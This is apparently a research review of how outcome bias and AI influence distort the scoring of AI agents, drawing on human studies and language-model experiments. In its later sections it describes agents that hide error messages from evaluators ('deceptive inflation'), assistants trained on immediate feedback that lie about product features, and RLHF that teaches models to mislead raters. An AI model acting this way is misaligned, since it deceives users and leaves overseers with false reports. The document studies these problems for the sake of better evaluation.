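In the two-dice game, training on results can give a much weaker signal than training on choices. Suppose developers train an agent to choose the fair die by subtracting 1 whenever the split is selfish. The agent loses an average of 0.67 per roll with the selfish die and 0.33 with the fair die, so it will eventually learn to choose the fair one. But it would need about 16 rolls of each die before the expected gap between these averages was twice its standard error. If the developers can see which die the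 agent chose, they can instead subtract 1 for the selfish die and nothing for the fair one. The gap is then three times as large and unaffected by luck.

Copying the way people punish would be worse than scoring results at face value. The players in the first game punished bad luck but gave no matching credit for good luck. Suppose a safe action always yields 0.5 and a risky one yields 0 or 1.2 with equal chances, for an average of 0.6. An evaluator who doubles every shortfall below 0.5 will score the bad result at −0.5, which lowers the risky action's average score to 0.35. Training would then favor the safe action, although its average result is lower.

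Punishing accidents can also do lasting damage when AI agents respond to each other. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, which studies learning agents whose actions are sometimes reversed by mistake, notes that punitive strategies are highly sensitive to such errors. For example, "grim trigger" cooperates until the other side fails to cooperate once, then never cooperates again. If two agents follow it and each makes a mistake in 5% of rounds, the chance that they are still cooperating after 20 rounds is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

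Developers use scores to teach AI systems, but also to describe them, choose between them and decide which to withdraw. If both export agents skipped the same call, a report that describes one as more reckless is false, whether or not an AI system can deserve blame. Comparing systems is closer to choosing a partner than to punishing one, and Martin and Cushman's players mostly ignored luck when they chose. So even someone who sees training scores purely as a tool has reason to keep luck out of comparisons, for accuracy rather than fairness.

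Someone might argue that an advanced AI system could deserve praise and blame as people do. The control principle would then rule out blaming it for bad luck, but might also rule out blaming it for anything at all. Developers choose its training data, training method and tasks, so its character is at least as much a matter of luck as a person's. Those who hold people responsible for acting on characters they didn't choose could hold the system responsible too, while anyone who thinks this kind of luck removes responsibility would have to excuse both people and the system.

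### What an experiment could settle

Developers can run the test that Cushman planned, and unlike psychologists, they can make identical copies of a learner. They could train one copy on the results of its choices and another on the expected value of those choices, then compare the expected value of each copy's choices in new tasks. They could also vary how much of the agent's work the evaluator sees. If the teaching account is right, scores based on results should help most when the evaluator can't see carelessness directly. When the evaluator sees every choice and knows the odds, the copy trained on expected value should learn faster.

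Copies would also help with one objection to Zimmerman, that it is hard to know what Georg would have done if he had heard the insults. Developers can rerun a model with one fact changed and count how often it makes the same choice. For example, they could check whether the lucky export agent would have skipped the test call on a day when tool A was down.

These tests could show which feedback teaches better and how similar two agents are, but not whether equally careless agents deserve equal blame or what an AI system would need to be like to deserve any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about people, saying that a complete psychological explanation of our intuitions about luck would still leave open whether those intuitions are correct. Nautilus likewise calls the question of whether to hold people morally responsible for luck "beyond the reach of science".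 If the unlucky driver deserves more blame, he deserves it even if he would drive just as carefully after a lighter punishment.

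## Whether evaluators can set a known result aside

Someone who grades an export agent after a run has usually seen how the run ended. To score the agent's choice by the information it had at the time, they have to judge the choice as if they didn't know the outcome. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people can do this. More recent experiments have tested language models, which can also act as evaluators.

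### The surgery case

Baron and Hershey gave 20 undergraduates a list of 15 medical decisions. In the first, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have it die from it. His physician goes ahead, and the operation succeeds. Another case, far from the first in the list, is identical except that the man dies. The students rated each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), with a reminder to judge the quality of the thinking behind it.

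The students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although they knew about the 8% risk in both cases. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.00 and 0.75. Across all seven pairs of matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. Many students said they had remembered and repeated their first answer, which probably hid part of the effect.

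Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the result should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored it, but all four had rated the successes higher.

Another possible explanation was that the students suspected a physician knew more than the case described, so the third experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated taking the gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated taking the safe $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. The students were partly comparing the choice with what the other option would have brought, as a hindsight-best label does.

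People also sometimes say "bad decision" when they only mean that things went badly. In the fourth experiment, 29 students therefore predicted each physician's future competence, as a guide for patients. They knew that other staff performed the operations and that the physician had no information that the students lacked. Physicians whose cases turned out well still scored 3.4 points higher on a 100-point scale, even though Baron and Hershey excluded students who thought the result should count. The effect was small, but the result should not have changed the scores.

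In the fifth experiment, 111 students each imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for them both, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other had unknown proportions. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching is sensible after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, and a mistake after a red card. The classmate who lost both times therefore made the better decision. But of the 29 students who read that the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

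Baron and Hershey suggest that a death during surgery draws attention to the arguments against operating. Their second experiment supported this for physicians' decisions about surgery but not for patients' decisions or decisions about medical tests, so this shift in attention explains at most part of the outcome's effect on judgments. Some students treated luck as a lasting trait, and one defended using the result because it shows that a physician "has good luck with his decisions".

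### A replication with 692 people

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people. Each person read only one version and had to answer questions about the 8% risk, the decision-maker and the result before rating the decision.

| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Gap in standard deviations |
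|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The corresponding gaps in the original experiment were 0.53 and 0.21 standard deviations. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the original students saw both versions and could keep their answers consistent.

Most people in the replication thought the result should count. Asked to rate this from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), they gave an average of 4.44 after a success and 4.20 after a failure. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and they still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), a gap of 0.64 standard deviations.

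So most of these people weren't trying to set the result aside. The evidence that people can't do it when they want to comes from the 44, and the estimate for such a small group is imprecise (95% interval 0.21 to 1.08). People also answered the question about the result just after rating a decision with the result in view, so some may have been justifying that rating. Developers who want raters to ignore results should at least tell them so, since raters are unlikely to assume it.

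Aiyer and colleagues also cite evidence from outside the laboratory. Basketball coaches are more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it. People's trust in someone who invests money for them depends on how the investments turned out, even when the returns were due to chance alone.

### Misjudging the odds

Hindsight bias and outcome bias are separate errors, although they often occur together. Suppose the log showed a 90% success rate for tool A, the AI chose it, and it failed. If the evaluator now thinks the log pointed to a success rate of only 70%, that is hindsight bias, because the evaluator has misjudged the odds. If the evaluator agrees that the log showed 90% but still marks the choice down because the tool failed, that is outcome bias.

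The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. He told people how a story had ended and asked how probable that ending would have seemed to someone who didn't know it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities given by people who didn't know the ending. Baron and Hershey stated the odds in their cases to prevent this error, but the outcome still affected the ratings. Giving an evaluator the correct success rates should therefore reduce hindsight bias, but it won't remove outcome bias.

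A 1981 study of nurses shows how hard it is to judge a decision separately from its outcome. As Baron and Hershey describe it, Terence Mitchell and Laura Kalb asked nurses to judge other nurses who had made mistakes, such as leaving a bed rail down. Some read that the patient fell out of bed, and others read that nothing happened. Knowing the result changed how probable the nurses thought it had been and how responsible they held the other nurse. Mitchell and Kalb argued that the first change didn't explain the second, because nurses who thought the result more probable didn't reliably assign more responsibility. The change in judged probability may not have been a mistake, since a fall is some evidence that the patient was restless.

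### What outcome bias does to a score

A biased evaluator may do less damage in training than these experiments suggest. Suppose the evaluator's score is a mixture of the two quantities:

score = (1 − b) × expected value + b × realized value

Here b is the weight an evaluator gives the result, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (scoring nothing else). With b = 0.3, choosing tool A scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93 when the tool works and 0.63 when it fails. These scores average 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.63 = 0.9, which is A's expected value. The average is the same for any b, because realized value averages out to expected value. Outcome bias of this kind only makes the scores noisier, and less so than scoring results alone.

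The average is wrong if evaluators, like the players in the first dice game, punish bad luck more than they reward good luck. Training then favors overly cautious actions. Neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues had a group that rated the decision without knowing the result, so their experiments can't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

Averaging also doesn't help an evaluator who reviews one serious incident, or who compares two systems on a handful of runs.

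### When the decision-maker is a machine

People may give results more weight when they judge a machine than when they judge a person. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues wrote scenarios in which either a machine or a person could act, such as an excavator operator accidentally digging up a grave. Hidalgo reports that the experiments randomly assigned 5,904 people to read about a machine or a human. Participants rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong each action was, and the researchers fitted a formula that predicts wrongness from the other two ratings.

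In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo sums up the finding as "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." People were less forgiving of machines than of humans in accidents, especially when someone got hurt.

A follow-up asked why. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, analyzed answers from 625 people in the UK. Everyone read nine scenarios about "Alice", who was either a person or one of four machines. The descriptions of the machines varied in agency (the ability to plan and act) and in experience (the ability to feel). The formula was:

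wrongness = constant + a × harm + b × intention + c × harm × intention

All ratings run from 0 to 1. For humans, the fitted constant was 0.161, with a = 0.204, b = 0.372 and c = 0.226. For machines in general, the constant was 0.199, with a = 0.334, b = 0.216 and c = 0.158. The table gives the wrongness the published formulas predict for the most harmful actions.

| Who acted | Pure accident | Fully intentional |
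|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Machine (all descriptions) | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Machine with low agency | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Machine with high agency | 0.41 | 0.95 |

People judged the machine's accident more harshly than the human's, and its deliberate harm slightly less harshly. When the machine was described as having more agency, their judgments of it were closer to their judgments of humans. Describing it as able to feel had no reliable effect. Hidalgo's summary overstates the difference, because people also judged machines more harshly when the harm was intentional, though intention mattered less than it did for humans.

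These experiments don't measure outcome bias directly, because they don't hold the decision fixed and change the result. In one scenario, Alice can either save half of a town of 10,000 for certain or try to evacuate everyone with a 50% chance of success, so both options save 5,000 people on average. She tries to evacuate everyone and fails, but nobody in the follow-up read a version in which she succeeded. The findings still give developers a reason to check whether their raters penalize an AI agent's bad luck more than they would a colleague's, and whether this depends on how the instructions describe the agent.

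### Users who rate an agent for their own choices

People also rate AI systems they have just used, and the outcome may depend partly on their own actions. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalyzed two experiments in which people searched buildings with a simulated robot. The robot entered each building first and advised whether to put on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear meant death, while wearing it unnecessarily wasted time. The robot followed a script, so people who worked with the same version got the same advice, and their results differed only because they followed or ignored it at different moments.

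People who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, for example by agreeing that it was concerned about their welfare. This held after Gurney and colleagues controlled for the robot's version and how often each person followed its advice. Each additional correct choice was associated with a rating 0.126 points higher on a 7-point scale in the first experiment and 0.100 points higher in the second. Ten more correct choices out of the 45 in the second experiment would therefore be associated with a rating one point higher for identical behavior by the robot.

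The evidence for other traits was weaker. Ratings of the robot's integrity rose with correct choices only in the first experiment. Ratings of its ability rose only in the second, where adding the users' choices didn't significantly improve the statistical model. The data are also correlational, so good results may not have caused the higher ratings. People who understood the robot's explanations better might have both chosen better and liked it more. An experiment that assigned results at random would settle this.

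### Language models as judges

Using a language model as the evaluator doesn't obviously solve the problem. Nakayashiki summarizes two studies of models that had been given the outcome. Guilherme Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment on how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people. The models they tested are now several generations old. In 2026, Misaki Matsuura and colleagues found that models' clinical judgments also shift when the models are given a patient's complete timeline, including what happened later.

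A model that reviews a patient's record or an agent's run usually gets the whole text, including the ending. Unlike a person, though, it can judge the same case again in a fresh session with no memory of the ending. Developers can also measure its bias directly by giving it the same run with a successful ending, a failed ending and no ending, then comparing the three scores. The version with no ending would provide the comparison that the experiments on people lacked.

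### Lessons written after one unlucky run

Some agents assess their own runs by writing lessons that they read before later runs. If a lesson treats bad luck as a mistake, the agent may read it many times, and the effect of one unlucky run won't simply average out. Nakayashiki tested this on 11 current models, using 256 synthetic tasks. A model wrote a lesson from a finished run, and a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run.

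The lesson-writing instructions came from ReasoningBank, a published method for giving agents this kind of memory, and they differ after a success and after a failure. After a failure, the model is told to think about why the run failed and to prefer concrete "recovery procedures". The session that chose the next tool had the full log and the result of the previous run, which was everything it needed to check the lesson. Nakayashiki fixed the tasks, the prompts and the analysis before the main run, which produced 90,084 valid answers.

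After the better tool failed by chance, models that read a lesson written from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% for models that read either an irrelevant note or a lesson from a successful run of the better tool. The failure lesson did little by itself, since models chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases when they read it alongside a report that the previous run had succeeded.

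Most of this effect came from tasks with no information in the log about whether failures were independent (about 18 percentage points, compared with 4 in the other tasks), where it was reasonable to question whether the tool was still broken. But with success rates of 90% and 60%, switching improves the chance of success only if the probability that the tool is still down is above one in three, because 0.9 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.6. The models had also been told that both tools were operational that day and that the log had been stable for months. Switching was therefore hard to justify even in these tasks, and it was a clear mistake in tasks where failures were logged as independent.

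A lucky success of the worse tool had almost no effect. The models chose that tool again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. This may be because only the failure instruction implies that something went wrong and needs fixing. Also, in the scripted runs, the agent that picked the better tool cited the tool's reliability, while the agent that picked the worse one gave no reason. That may have made the lucky choice easier to dismiss.

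The models behind this average differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a good decision, whether they had the standard lesson or the irrelevant note. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of about 5 and 3 percentage points. The other six were more easily misled. The table shows how often each of these six chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one. It includes results with lessons written under two revised instructions.

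| Model | Standard lesson | Lesson after a reminder to judge the decision | Lesson from one instruction for all results | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
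| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Each model read only its own lessons, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the weaker results came from writing bad lessons or from following them too readily. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its failure lessons but never chose it. In one lesson, it wrote that a single failure "does not show the selection was wrong". In three published examples where a lesson misled a model, the model had written that it should switch tools after an error within a run, then applied this to the first choice of the next run.

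Nakayashiki also tried a note that told the model to use the worse tool and gave no reason. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost always ignored this note, but failure lessons misled both models in more than a tenth of cases. Developers who test an agent's memory only by planting bad instructions could miss the errors that failure lessons cause.

The study is a preprint by a single author, and nobody has replicated it. Language models did most of the work, including the design, the analysis software and the draft, and no outside human reviewer has assessed the study. The models being tested chose between two tools in artificial tasks and never ran either. Each read one lesson once, whereas a working agent might collect hundreds and retrieve several at a time. The study gives good evidence that a lesson drawn from bad luck can lead to a worse choice, but it can't show how often this happens in practice.

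### Asking evaluators to ignore the result

The reminder in the table is a direct instruction to set the result aside, judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and recommend a different action only if it wasn't. It lowered the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. It almost eliminated the problem in Gemini 3.8 Flash but made no clear difference in Mistral Large 4.

Replacing the two standard instructions with a single one for both successes and failures lowered the rate to 3.1%. The new instruction also gave the model the option of saying that nothing needed to change. Nakayashiki made both changes together, so it isn't clear which one helped. Plausibly, a model stops looking for a mistake once the instructions no longer imply that there was one. Human reviewers might benefit from the same change, since it is hard to answer "Nothing" when the question on an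 incident form is "What went wrong with this decision?"

Every failure in the experiment was bad luck, so the remedies could not do harm there. An agent that has learned to dismiss single failures may be slow to notice when a tool has broken. Testing this would require tasks in which some failures signal a lasting fault.

The experiment also suggests a simpler remedy, which is for an agent to add each result to its log and write a lesson only when the log shows a pattern. With the irrelevant note, the models still had the information that the better tool had just failed, but they chose the worse one only 0.4% of the time. That information alone did almost no harm without a lesson based on it. Nakayashiki proposes a related test, in which the memory records the failure as a fact, without any advice.

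Understanding outcome bias isn't enough for people to avoid it. Baron and Hershey found the bias even in students who thought that results were irrelevant, and they recommend reviewing a decision from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ovul Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before the evaluation reduced the bias. This gives evaluators something else to consider, but they still know the result.

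### Hiding the result, or rating before it arrives

An evaluator who doesn't know the result can't be influenced by it. With an AI agent, developers can cut the record off just before the tool responds and ask reviewers to score what remains. They need to remove anything that reveals the result, such as later error messages or an apology to the customer. They also need to include successful runs, because reviewers who receive only failed runs will know the result anyway.

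When the record is incomplete, hiding the result deprives the evaluator of useful evidence. A failure can be a clue that the agent overlooked something, or it can reveal a danger that the evaluator hadn't thought of, such as a tool that sometimes deletes the original records. One solution is for the evaluator to score the decision and save that score before looking at the result. If the result reveals a fact that the agent could have known at the time, the evaluator can change the score and name the fact, but the failure alone would not be a sufficient reason to change it.

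The evaluator should look just as hard for such facts after a success. Otherwise only unlucky decisions will lose points on the second reading, and the corrections will reintroduce outcome bias. Checking every success may be impractical, but checking a random sample would show how often successful runs contain the same mistakes.

Evaluators can also keep the result out of the score by approving or rejecting a plan before it runs. The score then depends on what they expect to happen, and much of that expectation may come from the agent's own description of its plan.

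## Whether a prediction of value can be trusted when the AI shapes it

Suppose two export agents describe their plans to an evaluator who hasn't seen the log. One proposes tool A and truthfully reports that it works 90% of the time. The other proposes tool B and claims it works 99% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. If the evaluator believes both agents, the plan to use tool A scores 0.9 and the worse plan, to use tool B, scores 0.99.

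This problem is more serious than the outdated manual because the agent's own words cause the error, so training can make it grow. The manual's error stays the same whatever the agent does. Any wording that raises the evaluator's estimate gets a higher score, and reinforcement learning makes that wording more common, whether or not the agent has anything like an intention to deceive.

People are poor at noticing this from the conversation alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about science, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently wrong model 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67% of the time. Without this feedback,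 they followed the wrong model 48% of the time and the right one 38%. Participants had little knowledge to check the model against, since students in a trial run got only 47% of the questions right with two options to choose from. An evaluator reading an unfamiliar plan often has just as little knowledge to check it against.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define two ways to value a conversation between a user and an AI assistant. Both use s for the state of the world, such as which features each television in a shop has, and z for the user's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the value the user can expect from acting on z in world s.

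- Foresight value is the average of EU(s, z) when s follows b(s | z), the user's own beliefs after the conversation.
- Expected hindsight value is the average of EU(s, z) when s follows P_W(s | z_W), the beliefs of a world model (a program that predicts consequences) with its own information z_W.

The user's state of mind belongs in both formulas because advice is supposed to affect what the user does, but in foresight value, z also determines how likely each state of the world seems. Developers can prevent this in hindsight value by keeping the conversation out of the world model's input.

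Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. An honest assistant says so, and the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0. A dishonest assistant says that the cheapest set has 8K, and the customer, now 95% sure that it does, buys it. If a suitable set is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the foresight value of the lie is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. A world model with access to the product listing predicts a value of −1. Foresight ratings therefore favor the lie, while hindsight ratings favor the honest answer.

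### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shopping assistants. The assistant could see the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer had to ask about the features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated what happened after the purchase and gave the feedback. It visited two shops, each with its own chatbot, and picked the one whose service it preferred. Training used 10,000 of these comparisons for each kind of shopping task.

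Under immediate feedback, the simulated customer compared the shops right after the conversations. Under partial hindsight, it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement. The experiment scored true utility separately:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

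A customer who paid $1,000 when a suitable product cost $800 would therefore score 0.8. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model, and DPO trains the assistant directly on the comparisons.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
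| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. Under PPO, utility ended at −0.71, much worse than if every customer had left without buying. Only an unsuitable purchase can score below zero, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement, yet almost all of them were delighted with the service. Assistants for restaurants and online courses showed the same pattern.

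A study with 200 people tested two Llama-3-8B assistants trained with DPO. Participants shopped with one of them, rated it, learned whether their purchase was suitable, and rated the assistant again. They could then return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
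| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. The study used just ten shopping scenarios and prewritten replies, but the differences in the other three rows are large.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up on the same models, reports that this kind of training systematically makes them more indifferent to the truth. Because it reuses those models, it describes the damage more fully but doesn't independently confirm that immediate feedback causes it.

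### Why this is not a case for scoring single results

Expected hindsight value is still an expectation, so the experiment does not show that it is better to judge decisions by their outcomes. It is the same expected value that this debate started with, but calculated from the world model's information instead of the user's beliefs. Training uses simulated outcomes one at a time, but only to estimate that expectation.

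Luck also played almost no part in the experiment. The assistant could see every product's features, so it had the facts that determined whether a purchase would be suitable, except where a feature was listed as "not specified". Expected value and realized value therefore almost always agreed, so the experiment provides little evidence for judging by one rather than the other. An evaluator who had read the product listing could have marked down the false claim about 8K before anyone bought a television.

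To separate the two, the shop would need products that sometimes fail at random. If 5% of a reliable brand's televisions broke in the first week, judging by a single result would sometimes penalize good advice, as with tool A. Using a world model that reported the 5% failure rate would avoid this, and the assistant couldn't lower the reported rate by anything it said.

So the evidence supports keeping the AI from influencing the estimate. A further test by Liang and colleagues is consistent with this. When they replaced the 70B world model with the assistant's own much smaller model, PPO training still produced a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger model. The smaller model predicted outcomes less accurately, but its mistakes didn't depend on what the assistant had told the customer.

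The world model also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps misstates the difference in value between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest values a step can have. With γ = 0.9 and values between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 10. Stopping after ten steps could then cause an error of up to 3.1, and stopping after fifty an error of at most 0.05. A rating taken when the customer unpacks the television is little help if the main risk is that it breaks in its second year.

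### How far to trust a separate world model

Keeping the conversation out of the world model stops the assistant from creating new errors in it, but the assistant can still benefit from errors already there. If the world model overrates one brand, training will teach the assistant to sell that brand.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that predictions of value can become less reliable as the AI being judged changes. In its experiments, one model proposed changes to the training of language models, and another predicted how much each change would help. The researchers carried out proposals from 60 test situations at several points in training and compared the predicted rewards with the real ones. Early on, a predictor that never changed was about as reliable as one that the researchers kept updating, but the unchanged predictor became less reliable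 as the proposing model changed. Checking estimates against results is therefore especially important when a system is learning to score well on those estimates.

How developers train the world model matters too. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) started with a model that predicted the hazards of a robot's push to within 2.4 percentage points. Further training on comparisons, in which a truthful judge picked the more realistic of two predicted outcomes, moved 33 to 43 points of probability onto outcomes that could not occur in the reference set. Training on the outcomes themselves moved at most 1.4 points. Developers who want a world model with accurate odds should therefore be wary of training it on the kind of comparisons they use to train the assistant.

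Simulated outcomes don't always help an evaluator either. *Augur* (2026) gave language models the titles of 50 product and policy decisions, with and without a simulation of how people would react. The average improvement from the simulation was less than the 6 percentage points that the researchers had set in advance as a useful gain. GPT-5.2 gained 20 points from a 46% accuracy with titles alone, while a Claude Opus model lost 4 points from 84%. Nobody was trying to mislead these models, so the test doesn't measure how well an independent simulation protects against a persuasive assistant.

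### Evaluators who see less than the AI

The shopper had trouble predicting what would happen. Evaluators can also misjudge what has already happened, because the AI saw more of it than they did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an early mathematical account of this problem. In its main example, an agent installs graphics software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can hide error messages by adding an instruction to the installation command.

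An agent can raise its score by hiding errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 1, a failed one −1, and not trying 0. If the installation works half the time, an agent that leaves error messages visible averages 0. If the agent hides them, a failure leaves the same empty log as not trying. An evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log conceals a failure scores it at −0.2. The agent that hides errors then averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.4, although it fails just as often.

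Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the agent scores higher by making the evaluator overestimate its results more. If the evaluator treats every empty log as a hidden failure, the agent gains nothing by hiding failures, but it may learn to act when it shouldn't. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time. Trying it is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the agent should leave it alone. But leaving it alone produces an empty log, which the evaluator scores as −1, so the agent learns in training to try. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where an agent gives up real value so that the evaluator won't underrate it. A student does the same by spending a whole meeting proving to an adviser how much work they did last week, leaving no time to plan the next step.

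Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always produce the same log, at least one of these faults must appear whenever the agent that looks best to such an evaluator isn't truly the best. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the point quantitatively in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. A worse agent can rank higher only if the evaluator's error favors it by at least as much as its true performance falls short. The faults can also occur when luck affects the outcome. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the trained agent hides bad luck and accepts a penalty to reveal good luck.

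Experiments have since found similar effects with real evaluators. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that RLHF raised people's approval of a model's answers by 6 to 9 percentage points on a question-answering task and by 14 points on programming, while the answers became barely more correct. People also made more mistakes when judging the answers. They could see each answer in full but could not check it properly in the time they had.

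Ratings from ordinary users suggest that hindsight helps only when people recognize what went wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that clashed with their values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, but above average when users had taken on false beliefs, apparently without realizing it.

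These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. They also don't show that the bias in users' ratings carries over to the trained model. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not much change how often potentially disempowering replies appeared.

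Defenders of judging beforehand can fairly reply that an AI can also steer or hide results. The hidden error messages concealed a result, and Lang and colleagues imagine an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing. Hindsight didn't fully remove the problem from the shopping experiment either. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the assistant trained on partial hindsight mentioned only a suitable model at $950, although it could see another at $770. The customer bought the more expensive one, learned that it had adjustable racks and had no reason to complain. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so an assistant that talked someone out of a good purchase would have escaped notice. Scoring results, like scoring predictions, therefore requires information that the AI doesn't control. For an export, that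 means counting the records at the destination instead of relying on the agent's report.

### A test on the same decisions

Researchers could test this directly by scoring the same decisions in three ways: by a rating from someone who has just heard the AI's case, by a single real result, and by an estimate from someone who has the facts but hasn't heard the AI's case. They would need tasks with known odds so that they could compare each score with the true expected value. They would then train copies of the system on each kind of score and repeat the comparison. If the AI's influence is the main problem, the ratings should drift further from the true value as training goes on. Single results should vary widely but match the true value on average, and the independent estimates should stay close to it unless the system finds a mistake it can exploit.

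No published study seems to have compared all three. The closest is *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), which compared judgments of the same research ideas before and after someone tried them. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24 of the ideas, and human experts wrote 19. Researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, and reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the finished projects from 1 to 10.

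| Source of idea | Expected effectiveness | Effectiveness after the experiment | Overall score before | Overall score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.00 | 4.13 | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Human experts | 4.83 | 4.78 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Reviewers rated the AI's ideas clearly higher before anyone ran the experiments. Afterwards the order reversed, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance. For the most part, the earlier scores predicted the later ones only weakly.

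The study had no group that estimated each idea's prospects without reading the proposal written by the AI or the expert, so it can't show whether persuasive writing misled the reviewers or the ideas were hard to judge. Each idea was also tried only once, and a good idea can fail in a particular experiment. But bad luck should have affected both groups about equally, so it probably doesn't explain why the AI's ideas lost an average of 1.88 points of effectiveness while the experts' ideas lost 0.05.

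## How many results it takes to tell skill from luck

When each research idea gets only one trial, nobody can tell a bad idea from an unlucky one. Forecasting is a good field for working out how many trials would be enough, because researchers have both forecasts and results for thousands of questions. A forecaster states the probability of an event before anyone knows the result. If the event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, that probability is an estimate of the expected value, and the result is the realized value.

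### Why honest forecasts win on average

Researchers commonly grade forecasts with the Brier score. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is the result. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

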